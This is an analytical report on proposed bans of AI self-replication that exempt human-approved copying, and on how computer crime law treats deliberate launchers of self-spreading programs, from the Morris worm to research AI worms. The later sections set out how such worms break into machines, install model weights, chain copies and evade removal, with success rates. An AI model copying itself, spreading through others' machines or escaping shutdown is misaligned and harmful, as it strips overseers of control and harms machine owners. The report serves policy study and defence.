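# Approval-based bans on AI self-replication and people who launch self-spreading AI on purpose

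## What an approval-based ban says and whom it exempts

An approval-based ban on AI self-replication forbids an AI system from copying itself without human approval. Since 2024, groups of scientists and campaigners have proposed such bans as part of longer lists of "red lines", limits that AI developers in every country would have to respect. They fear a system that spreads from computer to computer until nobody can switch all of it off. The exception for approved copying would let engineers keep copying AI models onto new servers, as they do every day.

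Some people may want an AI system to spread. A criminal may want a program that takes over other people's computers, a state may want a cyberweapon, and a reckless user may be curious how far a program gets. This report uses "launcher" to mean a person or body that deliberately starts an AI system, intending it to copy itself or knowing that it might. Under an approval-based ban, the launcher is also the approver, so the ban appears to exempt the people most likely to release a spreading AI on purpose. The usual answer is that such launches are misuse, which other laws, such as those on computer crime, cover. The strength of that answer depends first on what the proposed bans forbid.

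### How an AI system copies itself

Here, self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. The copy needs the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and the software that runs them and connects them to tools. The system has to find a machine with enough computing power, gain access to it, copy the files over and start the software. To last, the copy also has to keep running when someone tries to shut it down.

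In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count this ability among those that could help an AI system escape human control. In February 2026 they judged that models could not yet reliably complete some of the steps, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. In at least one laboratory study, though, researchers presented weights and code to a model as its own, and the model copied them to a new server. They chart test results from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are now old models, so their judgement is a poor guide to what the systems of late 2026 can do.

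Nothing in these steps depends on anyone's motive. Take a program built around an open-weight model, that is, a model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its software can look for machines, copy files and start processes. The same program might spread in three ways:

- (a) It spreads on its own initiative. Its owner told it to keep a website running. The program finds that its server will shut down at midnight and copies itself to another one. Nobody asked for that.
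- (b) It spreads on a thief's order, through stolen machines. The thief tells it to break into computers with leaked passwords, install itself there and collect bank details.
- (c) It spreads on its owner's order, through rented machines. The owner gives it a payment account and tells it to rent servers, put copies on them and carry on for as long as the money lasts.

The three differ in who wanted the copy and whose machine it is on, so an investigator who looked only at the files on the hundredth machine might find no difference between them.

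### The two main wordings

The older wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which has five red lines. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the forum that hosted the meeting, describes it in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Under the red line on replication, no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it still applies to a program that changes itself a little each time.

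The other wording comes from the campaign for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a letter that two civil society organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025. The letter urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, but it leaves the choice of lines to them and includes none on replication. The wording is one of the examples in the questions and answers on the campaign's website. It would prohibit "the development and deployment" of systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit it to Chinese and American scientists, add that the campaign endorses no specific line, and expect diplomats and scientists to settle the definitions.

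It would be unfair to read either sentence as strictly as a law, but negotiators would start from these sentences, and both leave the same questions open.

Neither group required the human who approves to be the developer, the owner of the receiving machine, a public official or a person with any right to decide. "Authorization" arguably implies a person with authority, while "approval" needs only a person who agrees. The campaign's organisers do not draw that distinction, and they present their line as the scientists' own.

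An approval-based ban also doesn't restrict the purpose of the copying. A human's approval counts equally whether the copying is meant to back up a hospital's system or to rob the hospital.

Neither wording makes clear how many copies one approval can cover. Suppose that each copy in the thief's network installs two more, and that this happens ten times over. The thief's one order has then produced 2,046 new copies. If an approval can cover everything that follows from it, all of them are lawful under the ban. If every copy needs its own approval, the thief's order covers only the first step, and the later copies breach the ban.

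Only IDAIS used the words "and assistance"; the Global Call wording drops that requirement. On a strict reading, the IDAIS ban requires both approval and assistance, so a program that copies itself with permission but without human help violates it. The thief's program would therefore violate the ban from the moment it spreads unaided, though he could claim that he assisted by supplying the passwords. On a looser reading, a program violates the ban only when both approval and assistance are missing, so the thief's order is enough to exempt his program.

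Oddly, the word "explicit" makes the exception apply more clearly to people who openly want the program to spread than to people who merely risk it. A reckless user who gives a program a goal and a budget, knowing that it might copy itself, has not explicitly approved any copying, so any copies breach the rule. But a thief who directly orders the program to copy itself has given explicit approval, so the exception applies.

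### A limit on conduct or a limit on design

All this assumes that the ban applies to acts of copying, so that someone who finds a copy asks whether a human approved it. On that reading, the rule limits what an AI system does, and case (a) breaks it but cases (b) and (c) do not. Both groups use the word "autonomous" in the title of their line, which supports this reading, because an AI system that follows an order to spread is not acting autonomously in one ordinary sense of the word.

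The texts better support a second reading, in which a developer breaks the rule by building or releasing a system that could copy itself without approval, even if it never does. IDAIS wrote that no system "should be able to" copy itself without approval, and the Global Call example concerns systems "capable of" doing so. Both phrases describe what a system can do. On this reading, the motive of the person who launches the system is irrelevant, because the developer has already broken the rule. FAR.AI's summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, also says that the scientists want to prohibit the development of systems that can autonomously replicate. The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus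 Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeated that developers must demonstrate this to their national authorities.

The design reading often reaches people who launch self-spreading AI on purpose, but not always. Under this reading, a lawful system must have a lock that blocks copying until a human approves, so the ban covers launches that use a system without one. But neither wording restricts who may give the approval. A thief who gets hold of a lawful system can approve the copying himself, and the ban does not cover that launch because the developer has complied in full.

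Safeguards against unapproved copying may not hold in open-weight models, because someone who can alter the model and the software around it can remove them. Anyone who does so has built a forbidden system, and the ban applies to them as its developer. But it gives the authorities no more power over them than any other prohibition they have decided to break.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) separates unacceptable uses, which humans may not make of AI, from unacceptable behaviours, which an AI system must not engage in whether or not a human requests them. Penalties after the event would typically enforce a use red line, while a behaviour red line can also be a set of design requirements that a developer must meet before release. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a background piece to the Global Call published on the OECD's AI policy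 website, states more firmly that a system must never cross a behaviour red line "even if explicitly instructed to do so".

That principle does not fit the replication line. The same piece describes self-replication as copying "without human approval". If a user's instruction counts as approval, then a system that copies itself on instruction has not crossed the line, and the promise that instructions make no difference is empty in this case. One could rescue the principle by requiring that the approval come from somebody other than the user who gives the order. Neither of the two main wordings includes such a condition. (Some proposals drop the approval exception altogether, which removes the conflict at a price.)

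### What the cyberattack line adds

The IDAIS statement from Beijing also covers some criminal uses of AI. A separate line rules out AI systems that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" if the attacks cause "serious financial losses" or comparable damage. This line has no exception for human approval, so a developer could not defend a system that breaks into a bank's computers by pointing out that somebody told it to.

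The line covers the thief's launch in case (b) if the damage is large enough. Worms that empty bank accounts or lock a company's files for ransom are clear examples. It is less clear whether the line covers a program that takes a little computing time from each of 50,000 home computers, because no single owner suffers a serious loss and the signatories did not provide for adding the losses up. Quiet spying may cost the victims no money for years. Coverage also depends on what "autonomously" means. The thief's worm qualifies if the word means that the system carries out the attack without step-by-step guidance, but the launcher is again exempt if it means that no human ordered the attack. The first meaning seems more likely because the verb is "execute", but a defence lawyer would certainly argue for the second.

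Case (c) is outside the line on any interpretation. An owner who rents servers and pays for them attacks nobody.

| Launch | Ban as a limit on conduct | Ban as a limit on design, program without a lock | Ban as a limit on design, program with a lock | Cyberattack line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) own initiative | breach | breach by the developer | the lock prevents it, if it works | applies only if the program also does serious damage by breaking in |
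| (b) thief, stolen machines | no breach | breach by the developer | no breach | breach if the harm is serious |
| (c) owner, rented machines | no breach | breach by the developer | no breach | no breach |

The organisers of the Global Call list comparable examples. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, which would cover some thieves but no honest renters. Another, their termination principle, would prohibit developing systems that nobody can immediately terminate once meaningful human control is lost. It might apply to the owner in case (c) if his copies have spread across so many servers that he cannot end them all. But it would apply because the copies are hard to stop, and his approval of the copying would still be valid.

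### Misuse and loss of control

The reply that launches are "misuse" relies on a classification whose standard source is Bengio and colleagues. They distinguish risks from misuse, "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm", from malfunctions, where systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and they count loss of control as a malfunction. By their definition, people have lost control when at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and they either cannot get it back or could do so only at extreme cost. Their glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it.

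Other documents define loss of control differently. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists self-replication among its possible sources. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the definitions in use and found no agreement. They observe that the European definition does not imply that the loss is permanent, whereas the International AI Safety Report and several other documents imply that there is no clear way back. They suggest treating loss of control as a matter of degree, from deviations that people can contain fairly easily up to human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead reserves the term for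 catastrophic cases, so that emergency planners know which events deserve their attention.

The choice matters for a self-spreading program of modest ability. Suppose that it runs on 500 rented servers and that the hosting companies need a week to find and delete it. Under the European wording, people have plausibly lost control for that week. Under the stricter definitions they have had an expensive nuisance. For the purposes of what follows, misuse is harm that a human brings about by using an AI system for a harmful purpose, and loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. (Which people count as responsible is itself in dispute.)

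On these definitions the two can occur together, because misuse describes how an episode began and loss of control describes the state it has reached. The thief who misuses the program on Monday may be unable to control it by Friday. Bengio and colleagues warn that their categories are not mutually exclusive. In the chapter on loss of control, they note that an AI system could undermine human control because someone designed or instructed it to, perhaps out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI. They consider it highly uncertain how common such people are and whether they could direct future systems in this way.

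An episode can also involve loss of control without any misuse. The owner in case (c), for example, may only want a program that earns enough to cover its own costs, but later find that he cannot stop it.

### The division-of-labour argument

The proposals tend to allocate the work without arguing for the allocation. At a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, which The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises, participants discussed systems that try to replicate themselves under the heading of loss of control. Malicious actors came up under other headings, chiefly chemical and biological weapons. The assumption seems to be that each group of rules can leave the other's cases alone. Set out as an argument, it has four premises:

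1. The replication ban exists to stop copying that no human decided on.
2. Where a human did decide on the copying, the wrong, if there is one, lies in that human's use of the system.
3. Misuse law forbids every seriously harmful use of this kind.
4. Misuse law can act in time and stop the copies.

In the division-of-labour argument, these premises imply that a replication ban need only cover copying that no human approved. If either of the last two premises is false, there may be a misuse gap, meaning launches that the replication ban exempts and that misuse law does not forbid, prevent or stop.

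The first two premises concern how to classify a problem, and the last two concern whether anyone solves it. A lawyer could establish the third from statutes alone, but the fourth needs evidence about police, hosting companies and the speed of software. Even advocates of red lines doubt the fourth. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that penalties may address some harms but "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". The paper makes this point in support of preventive rules on design, but it applies equally to a launch that a human approved and that ends in irreversible loss of control. An approval-based ban relies on penalties to deter such launches.

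Even so, the narrow rule has a good deal in its favour. States have to agree on it, and the organisers of the Global Call describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator" that rival governments can accept. A government that wants to keep some freedom for its own cyber units is more likely to sign a ban on unapproved copying than a ban on all copying.

Compliance with an approval-based ban is also easier to test. According to the background piece on the OECD site, copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes, unlike a vague offence such as "power-seeking". A tester can put an AI system in a sealed network, withhold approval and watch whether a second copy appears. No similar experiment can test a future customer's intentions, so adding a condition about purposes to the ban would turn a clear technical question into one for a jury.

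The approval exception reduces this advantage. The experts in London expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough to satisfy a red line. The Future Society reports that, when discussing weapons, they thought it would always be hard to verify whether a human had reviewed a machine's decision or merely rubber-stamped it. An inspector checking a signed approval for self-replication would have the same difficulty.

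The last argument for the narrow rule, that criminals ignore bans anyway, is persuasive for the thief in case (b) if the rule limits conduct. Someone already breaking into computers and stealing from bank accounts is unlikely to stop because a treaty also bans the copying. But a rule that limits design works on the developers who supply the systems, and most of them obey the law. The argument also doesn't apply to the owner in case (c), who rents his machines openly and might well obey a rule against launching the program if there were one.

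## The Morris worm and how computer crime law treats a deliberate launch

Premise 3 of the division-of-labour argument is that misuse law forbids every seriously harmful launch. American courts dealt with such a launch more than 35 years ago, after a student deliberately released a program that copied itself across the early internet by breaking into computers. He lost control of it within hours. The program contained no AI, but the student was otherwise a launcher, because he wanted it to copy itself and built it to do so.

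### A launch that its author could not recall

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he chose a worm to demonstrate that security on computer networks was poor. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defined a worm as a program that can run independently and "propagate a fully working version of itself to other machines". An AI system that fits this definition can self-replicate.

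Morris's worm could enter a machine in four ways. It exploited a flaw in each of two common network programs, one that handled mail and one that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords and exploited a feature that let a user of one computer work on another without logging in again.

Before copying itself, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris did not want copies to pile up, because they would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. But he feared that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine. At that ratio, 70 checks of an infected machine add ten surplus copies, each of which tries to spread to other machines. Morris had also counted on people shutting their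 computers down every week or two, removing the copies, but the worm reinfected machines far too quickly for that to help.

Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to hide that it came from Cornell. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection. The network route was clogged, so the message got through too late. A Cornell commission of inquiry found that Morris made "only minimal efforts" to halt the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility about it, according to *a nice summary of the Cornell report*, which Comer (1989) circulated online. Morris had also designed the worm to be hard to detect and kill, which made it harder for anyone, including him, to stop.

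Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected, though the usual figure is 6,000. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), traced that figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's machines. Someone then applied that rate to the whole network of about 60,000 machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. The Cornell commission could not confirm the 6,000 and said only that the total was "surely in the thousands".

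The worm's cost is also unclear. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* reported that most knowledgeable observers accepted a total of $200,000. That looks low, since two government laboratories alone put their losses at $72,500 and $100,000. The Harvard researcher estimated between $100,000 and $10 million. Most of the loss was staff time and computing time, because the worm destroyed no files. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased them.

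University researchers removed the worm from most sites within two days, with little help from government. Prosecutors had not indicted anyone by late March 1989, almost five months after the launch. A jury eventually convicted Morris, and in May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years of probation rather than prison. According to the Second Circuit, he also had to do 400 hours of community service and pay a $10,050 fine and the costs of his supervision.

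Morris's launch may not count as misuse if misuse requires a harmful purpose. He lost control of his program, but the Cornell commission concluded that he probably meant the worm to spread widely but not to destroy data, and it found no evidence that he meant it to replicate uncontrollably. The jury still convicted him, because the offence did not require a harmful purpose.

### What the prosecution had to prove

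Before the conviction, it was unclear whether the law allowed one. GAO reported in June 1989 that no federal statute specifically made releasing a virus or worm a crime. The nearest law was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and nobody had tried it on such a case. It was not settled whether a program that arrived by electronic mail, an ordinary and permitted channel, counted as unauthorized access, or whether a program that merely slowed a computer down prevented its authorized use. Members of Congress had introduced two bills to remove the uncertainty.

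Prosecutors won their case against Morris under a provision of the existing Act that covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization, damages information or prevents authorized use, and thereby causes a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued on appeal that "intentionally" applied to the whole provision, so the prosecution had to prove that he intended to keep others from using their computers. The government replied that the word applied only to the access.

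The Second Circuit sided with the government. The 1984 version of the provision used the word "knowingly" twice, before the access and again before the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, next to "accesses". The judges inferred that the prosecution had to prove intent to access computers without authorization, but not intent to cause damage. Some evidence supported Morris, including a House committee's description of the offence as "malicious damage", but the judges discounted it as isolated language. In an article in the *New York University Law Review*, Kerr notes that another federal appeals court rejected a similar argument about the 1994 version of the provision in *United States v. Sablan* (1996).

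This means that someone who deliberately sends a program into other people's computers cannot defend themselves by saying they expected it to be harmless. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reported that the university's commission accused Morris of "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, but under the judgment the prosecution did not have to prove such disregard.

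Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded the access he had. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all on the network, and could lawfully send mail to other machines and look up their users. The court disagreed, because he had not used the mail and lookup programs "in any way related to their intended function" but had used holes in them to get into machines where he had no account. Permission to use some computers on a network did not give him the right to enter the rest. The same reasoning would apply to someone who launches an AI agent that holds valid accounts on three machines and uses them to break into a fourth.

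### The offences in force now

The American provision has since changed, and the argument about word order has lost most of its importance. Section 1030(a)(5) of Title 18 in the U.S. Code (2014) has three tiers:

- (A) knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and as a result intentionally causing damage without authorization to a protected computer;
- (B) intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, and as a result recklessly causing damage;
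- (C) intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, and as a result causing damage and loss.

A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, so almost any machine on the internet qualifies. Under tier (C), the prosecution need not show that the defendant intended or foresaw the damage. A thief who launches a worm to wreck machines falls under (A). Somebody who repeated Morris's launch today would probably fall under (B), or under (C) if the jury doubted that he had been reckless.

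The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, describes damage broadly, as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A worm that makes a computer too slow to use impairs its availability. A worm that takes only a little spare computing time is a harder case. The fraud offence in section 1030(a)(4) doesn't apply if the intruder obtains only the use of the computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year, and it is unclear whether a prosecutor could add up a few cents from each of 50,000 home computers. But other parts of section 1030 punish intruders who obtain information, and a worm that reads a machine's files to find its next target probably obtains information.

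British law deals more simply with a worm that does no damage. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The offence does not require damage. The intent also does not have to concern any particular program, data or computer, which matters because someone who launches a worm usually doesn't know which machines it will reach. The launcher of an AI worm therefore cannot argue in defence that the worm picked its own victims.

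Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who commit an act they know is unauthorised, either intending to impair the operation of a computer or being reckless as to whether the act will impair it. *Computer misuse offences*, the part of the Act that contains these sections, sets the maximum sentence at ten years in prison. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, also lists the section 3A offence of making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in the other offences. Section 3A can cover people who build or sell a worm and leave the launch to somebody else.

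The British provision best suited to a dangerous launch is section 3ZA, *Unauthorised acts causing, or creating risk of, serious damage* (2015). The launcher must again know that the act is unauthorised. The act must cause serious damage "of a material kind" or create a significant risk of it, and the launcher must intend such damage or be reckless about it. The damage may be to human welfare or the environment in any place, or to the economy or national security of any country. Because creating the risk is enough, the offence can be complete before any serious damage occurs. If someone releases a worm that could shut down hospital systems, and a security company stops it after ten machines, the launcher could still be guilty. All three American tiers require actual damage.

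International treaties extend similar rules to many other countries. The most important is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, which Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* describes as the most widely accepted binding instrument on the subject. It dates from 2001 and requires each party to make certain acts crimes. Articles 2 to 6 cover illegal access, illegal interception of data, interference with data, interference with the functioning of a computer system, and misuse of devices, which includes making or distributing programs for committing the other four. A worm that breaks into computers falls under Article 2, and if it alters files or halts a system, it also falls under Article 4 or 5. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) counted 82 parties on 2 June 2026.

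The offences in the Budapest Convention require intent, so a country that enacted only what the convention requires would have no equivalent of the American and British offences that cover recklessness. It could still convict someone who did what Morris did of illegal access, since he meant his worm to enter the machines, but it might not be able to convict them for the disruption.

The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime covers the same five kinds of conduct in its Articles 7 to 11 and is open to every state, but it is not yet in force. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, and states can sign until 31 December 2026. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 72 states signed when it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The United States did not sign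 that day, and a State Department spokesperson told The Record that the country was still reviewing the treaty.

The convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and ratification has been slow. Vietnam, one of the first three states to ratify, did so on 17 April 2026, according to VOV World's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of Cybercrime Convention with UN*. States are still signing, but a signature alone does not oblige a state to create the offences. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists India and Norway among the states that signed on 25 September 2026.

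### The launcher who only risks a break-in

The American and British offences treat people strictly if they are reckless about causing damage, but much more leniently if they are reckless about entering a computer without permission. Morris intended his worm to enter other people's machines. A user could instead be reckless about entry if he gave an AI agent a budget and told it to stay online, knowing that it might guess a password and install itself on a stranger's server. He wouldn't want that to happen, but he would accept the risk.

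American tiers (B) and (C) require intentional access, and GAO explained that "intentionally" means the outcome was an objective of the conduct. For this user, the break-in was only a possibility. Tier (A) does not help prosecutors either, because he intended no damage. Discussing the 1986 amendments, the Second Circuit quoted a Senate report according to which Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. British prosecutors would have to show that the user knew his act was unauthorised, which is difficult if he only typed a general instruction on his own computer. Their case would be stronger if breaking in was the obvious way to carry out the instruction, but the outcome would still be uncertain.

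As a limit on conduct, the approval-based ban applies to this launch because nobody explicitly approved the copying. The ban therefore covers a launch that computer crime law may miss. However, the AI system's actions are what breached the ban, and neither of the two main wordings settles whether the user should be held responsible for them.

### Two meanings of "authorization"

The American statute and the Global Call's example of a replication ban both use the word "authorization", but with different meanings. In computer crime law, it means permission to use a machine, normally from the machine's owner. In the ban, it means a human's approval for an AI system to copy itself, and that human need not have any connection to the machine, so a program can have one kind of authorization without the other.

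| What happens | Machine's owner permits the entry | A human approves the copying | Computer crime | Breach of the ban as a limit on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief orders an AI worm to spread through other people's computers | no | yes | yes | no |
| A user launches an office agent, knowing that it might copy itself, and it does so on a company server that it may use freely | yes | no | no | yes |
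| Engineers copy a model to their own company's servers | yes | yes | no | no |
| An agent with orders to keep a website running breaks into a stranger's server and copies itself there | no | no | only if somebody intended the entry | yes |

The thief's launch is a crime because the owners of the machines never agreed to it, and his own approval doesn't change that. The office agent is the reverse case. Its user started it deliberately, knowing the risk, and nobody had approved a second copy. But there was no break-in, because the company had given the agent access to the server.

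Programs copied themselves with both kinds of permission long before AI agents existed. Spafford mentions that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built worms that moved from machine to machine to do useful work, and did not use them to break in. Morris's worm did much the same thing technically, but it was criminal because it entered machines whose owners had not agreed to it.

If negotiators gave "authorization" in the replication ban its meaning in computer crime law, the thief would lose his exemption, because he cannot consent for his victims. But the ban would then mostly repeat existing law on break-ins, and it would no longer cover the office agent, which had permission to use the server.

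Premise 3 is therefore largely true for spread by break-in. The law forbids the launch if the launcher intends the program to enter other people's machines, but it may not cover a launcher who merely risks that. The statutes don't mention AI, but this doesn't matter for these launches, because the offences consist of an entry or act without permission, a state of mind and, in some cases, damage. None of these depends on whether the program finds its next machine from a fixed list or with a language model. Because the offences require a lack of permission, the owner in case (c), who rents his servers, commits no break-in if the hosting companies permit the use, however many copies he ends up with.

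## Criminals launching AI worms on stolen machines

The thief in case (b), who orders an AI system to spread through other people's computers, commits a crime as soon as it enters the first one. Here the division-of-labour argument depends on premise 4, that misuse law can stop the copies in time. Whether that is true depends on how well such a program spreads and what it needs to keep running. In 2026 three research groups studied this by building AI worms, or parts of them, on machines they controlled. An AI worm is a program that spreads between machines by itself and uses an AI model to decide how.

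### A worm that plans its own attacks

The creator of an ordinary worm chooses its methods of breaking in before releasing it, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws those methods exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine. Most of the researchers were at the University of Toronto, with colleagues at the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. They built the worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. The software around the model supplies technical information, keeps track of what the worm has tried and carries out the attacks.

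When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. On weaker machines it installs only the surrounding software, which sends prompts to the model on a captured GPU machine. The attacker pays nothing for the stolen computing power. No AI company can cut off the worm, because the worm doesn't use any company's service.

The test network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and the researchers gave them weaknesses common in real company networks. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average it gained extensive access to 23.1 machines and put copies of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. Some of those copies had no model of their own, so they are not self-replication in the strict sense. The longest line of descent was seven generations. Guan and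 colleagues put the share of the network that the worm broke into at 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified.

The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended. It read the security advisories during the run and worked out attacks from them. Such a worm can therefore exploit vulnerabilities that its launcher did not know about at launch.

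### Copying the whole model

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, 2026) reports tests of whether a model could break into a machine and set up a complete copy there, including the weights. The researchers told each model to attack a web server in a test environment and install the copy on it. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered questions. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

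| Model | What it copied | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | a Qwen model | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | a Qwen model | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | a Qwen model | 36 | 29 | 81% |
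| GPT-5 | a Qwen model | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | a Qwen model | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | a Qwen model | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models are open-weight. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights, so they installed the largest of the Qwen models instead. The 81 per cent is therefore not strictly a rate of self-replication, though the difference would hardly matter to a thief. The IDAIS wording also covers new systems of similar or greater ability, but it doesn't clearly cover a strong model that installs a weaker one.

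Most of the failures came after the break-in. The largest Qwen model took full control of the target in 30 of its 47 attempts but produced only nine working copies. However, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 per cent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

In a separate test, Air and colleagues rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, from three cloud companies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine and left it alone. It broke into the second machine, installed itself and passed on the instruction, and the new copy did the same to the third. The researchers ended the test after 2 hours and 41 minutes, with a copy working on the fourth machine, which averages about 54 minutes for each new copy. They ran the test only once, so it shows that such a chain is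 possible but not how often one would succeed.

A worm keeps growing as long as each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. A copy that succeeds in 33 per cent of its attempts needs about three to make another. At 6 per cent, the largest Qwen model's rate when it attacked the third target in a chain, it needs about 17. According to Air and colleagues, each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would fit into a day. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Even a worm that fails at most attempts could therefore grow against targets this easy, provided it kept finding new ones.

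### Cheap household devices

Both of these worms need GPUs to run their models, and few machines on the internet have suitable ones. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports on whether a worm could run on smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Zhou and Freeman, who work on the Anthropic team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that small models "may be months away" from replicating on such devices.

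Their evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* in Tom's Hardware, the researchers spread a larger model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-word plan would take about an hour to write.

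A third experiment tested the spread itself, on eight simulated Android devices. According to Tom's Hardware, a model called GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. It reached all eight in four of five trials. Scripps News's *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* instead describes GLM-5.2 as copying itself from device to device, and as the only model that did so reliably, but GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and could not have fitted on the devices.

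The primary report's claims are narrower than its headline. Zhou and Freeman write that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can complete the process in simplified evaluations, while models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. So a large model can direct the spread of a small one, but the experiments do not show a small model spreading reliably on its own. The forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 assumes they keep improving at their past rate.

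Scripps News reports that the researchers also made the break-in easy by leaving the devices without passwords. In *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report published by ETV Bharat, Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois cautions that nobody has independently verified the work, though he found it unsurprising.

### How much harder real networks are

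Much of the case for scepticism comes from the researchers themselves. Air and colleagues planted one simple weakness in each target and left login details where a successful intruder would find them, which they admit is rare on real websites. The targets had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated attempts and no system for detecting intruders. The instruction also named the target, whereas a worm at large would have to find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a large enough GPU. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it too soon to panic, although one of them, Casanova-Mazet, called the rate of improvement "genuinely new".

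However, the researchers held back in ways that a criminal would not. Guan and colleagues left out features that would have helped their worm hide, and Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task. The results are therefore a poor guide to the most an attacker could do, and also to an average company's risk, because the targets were soft.

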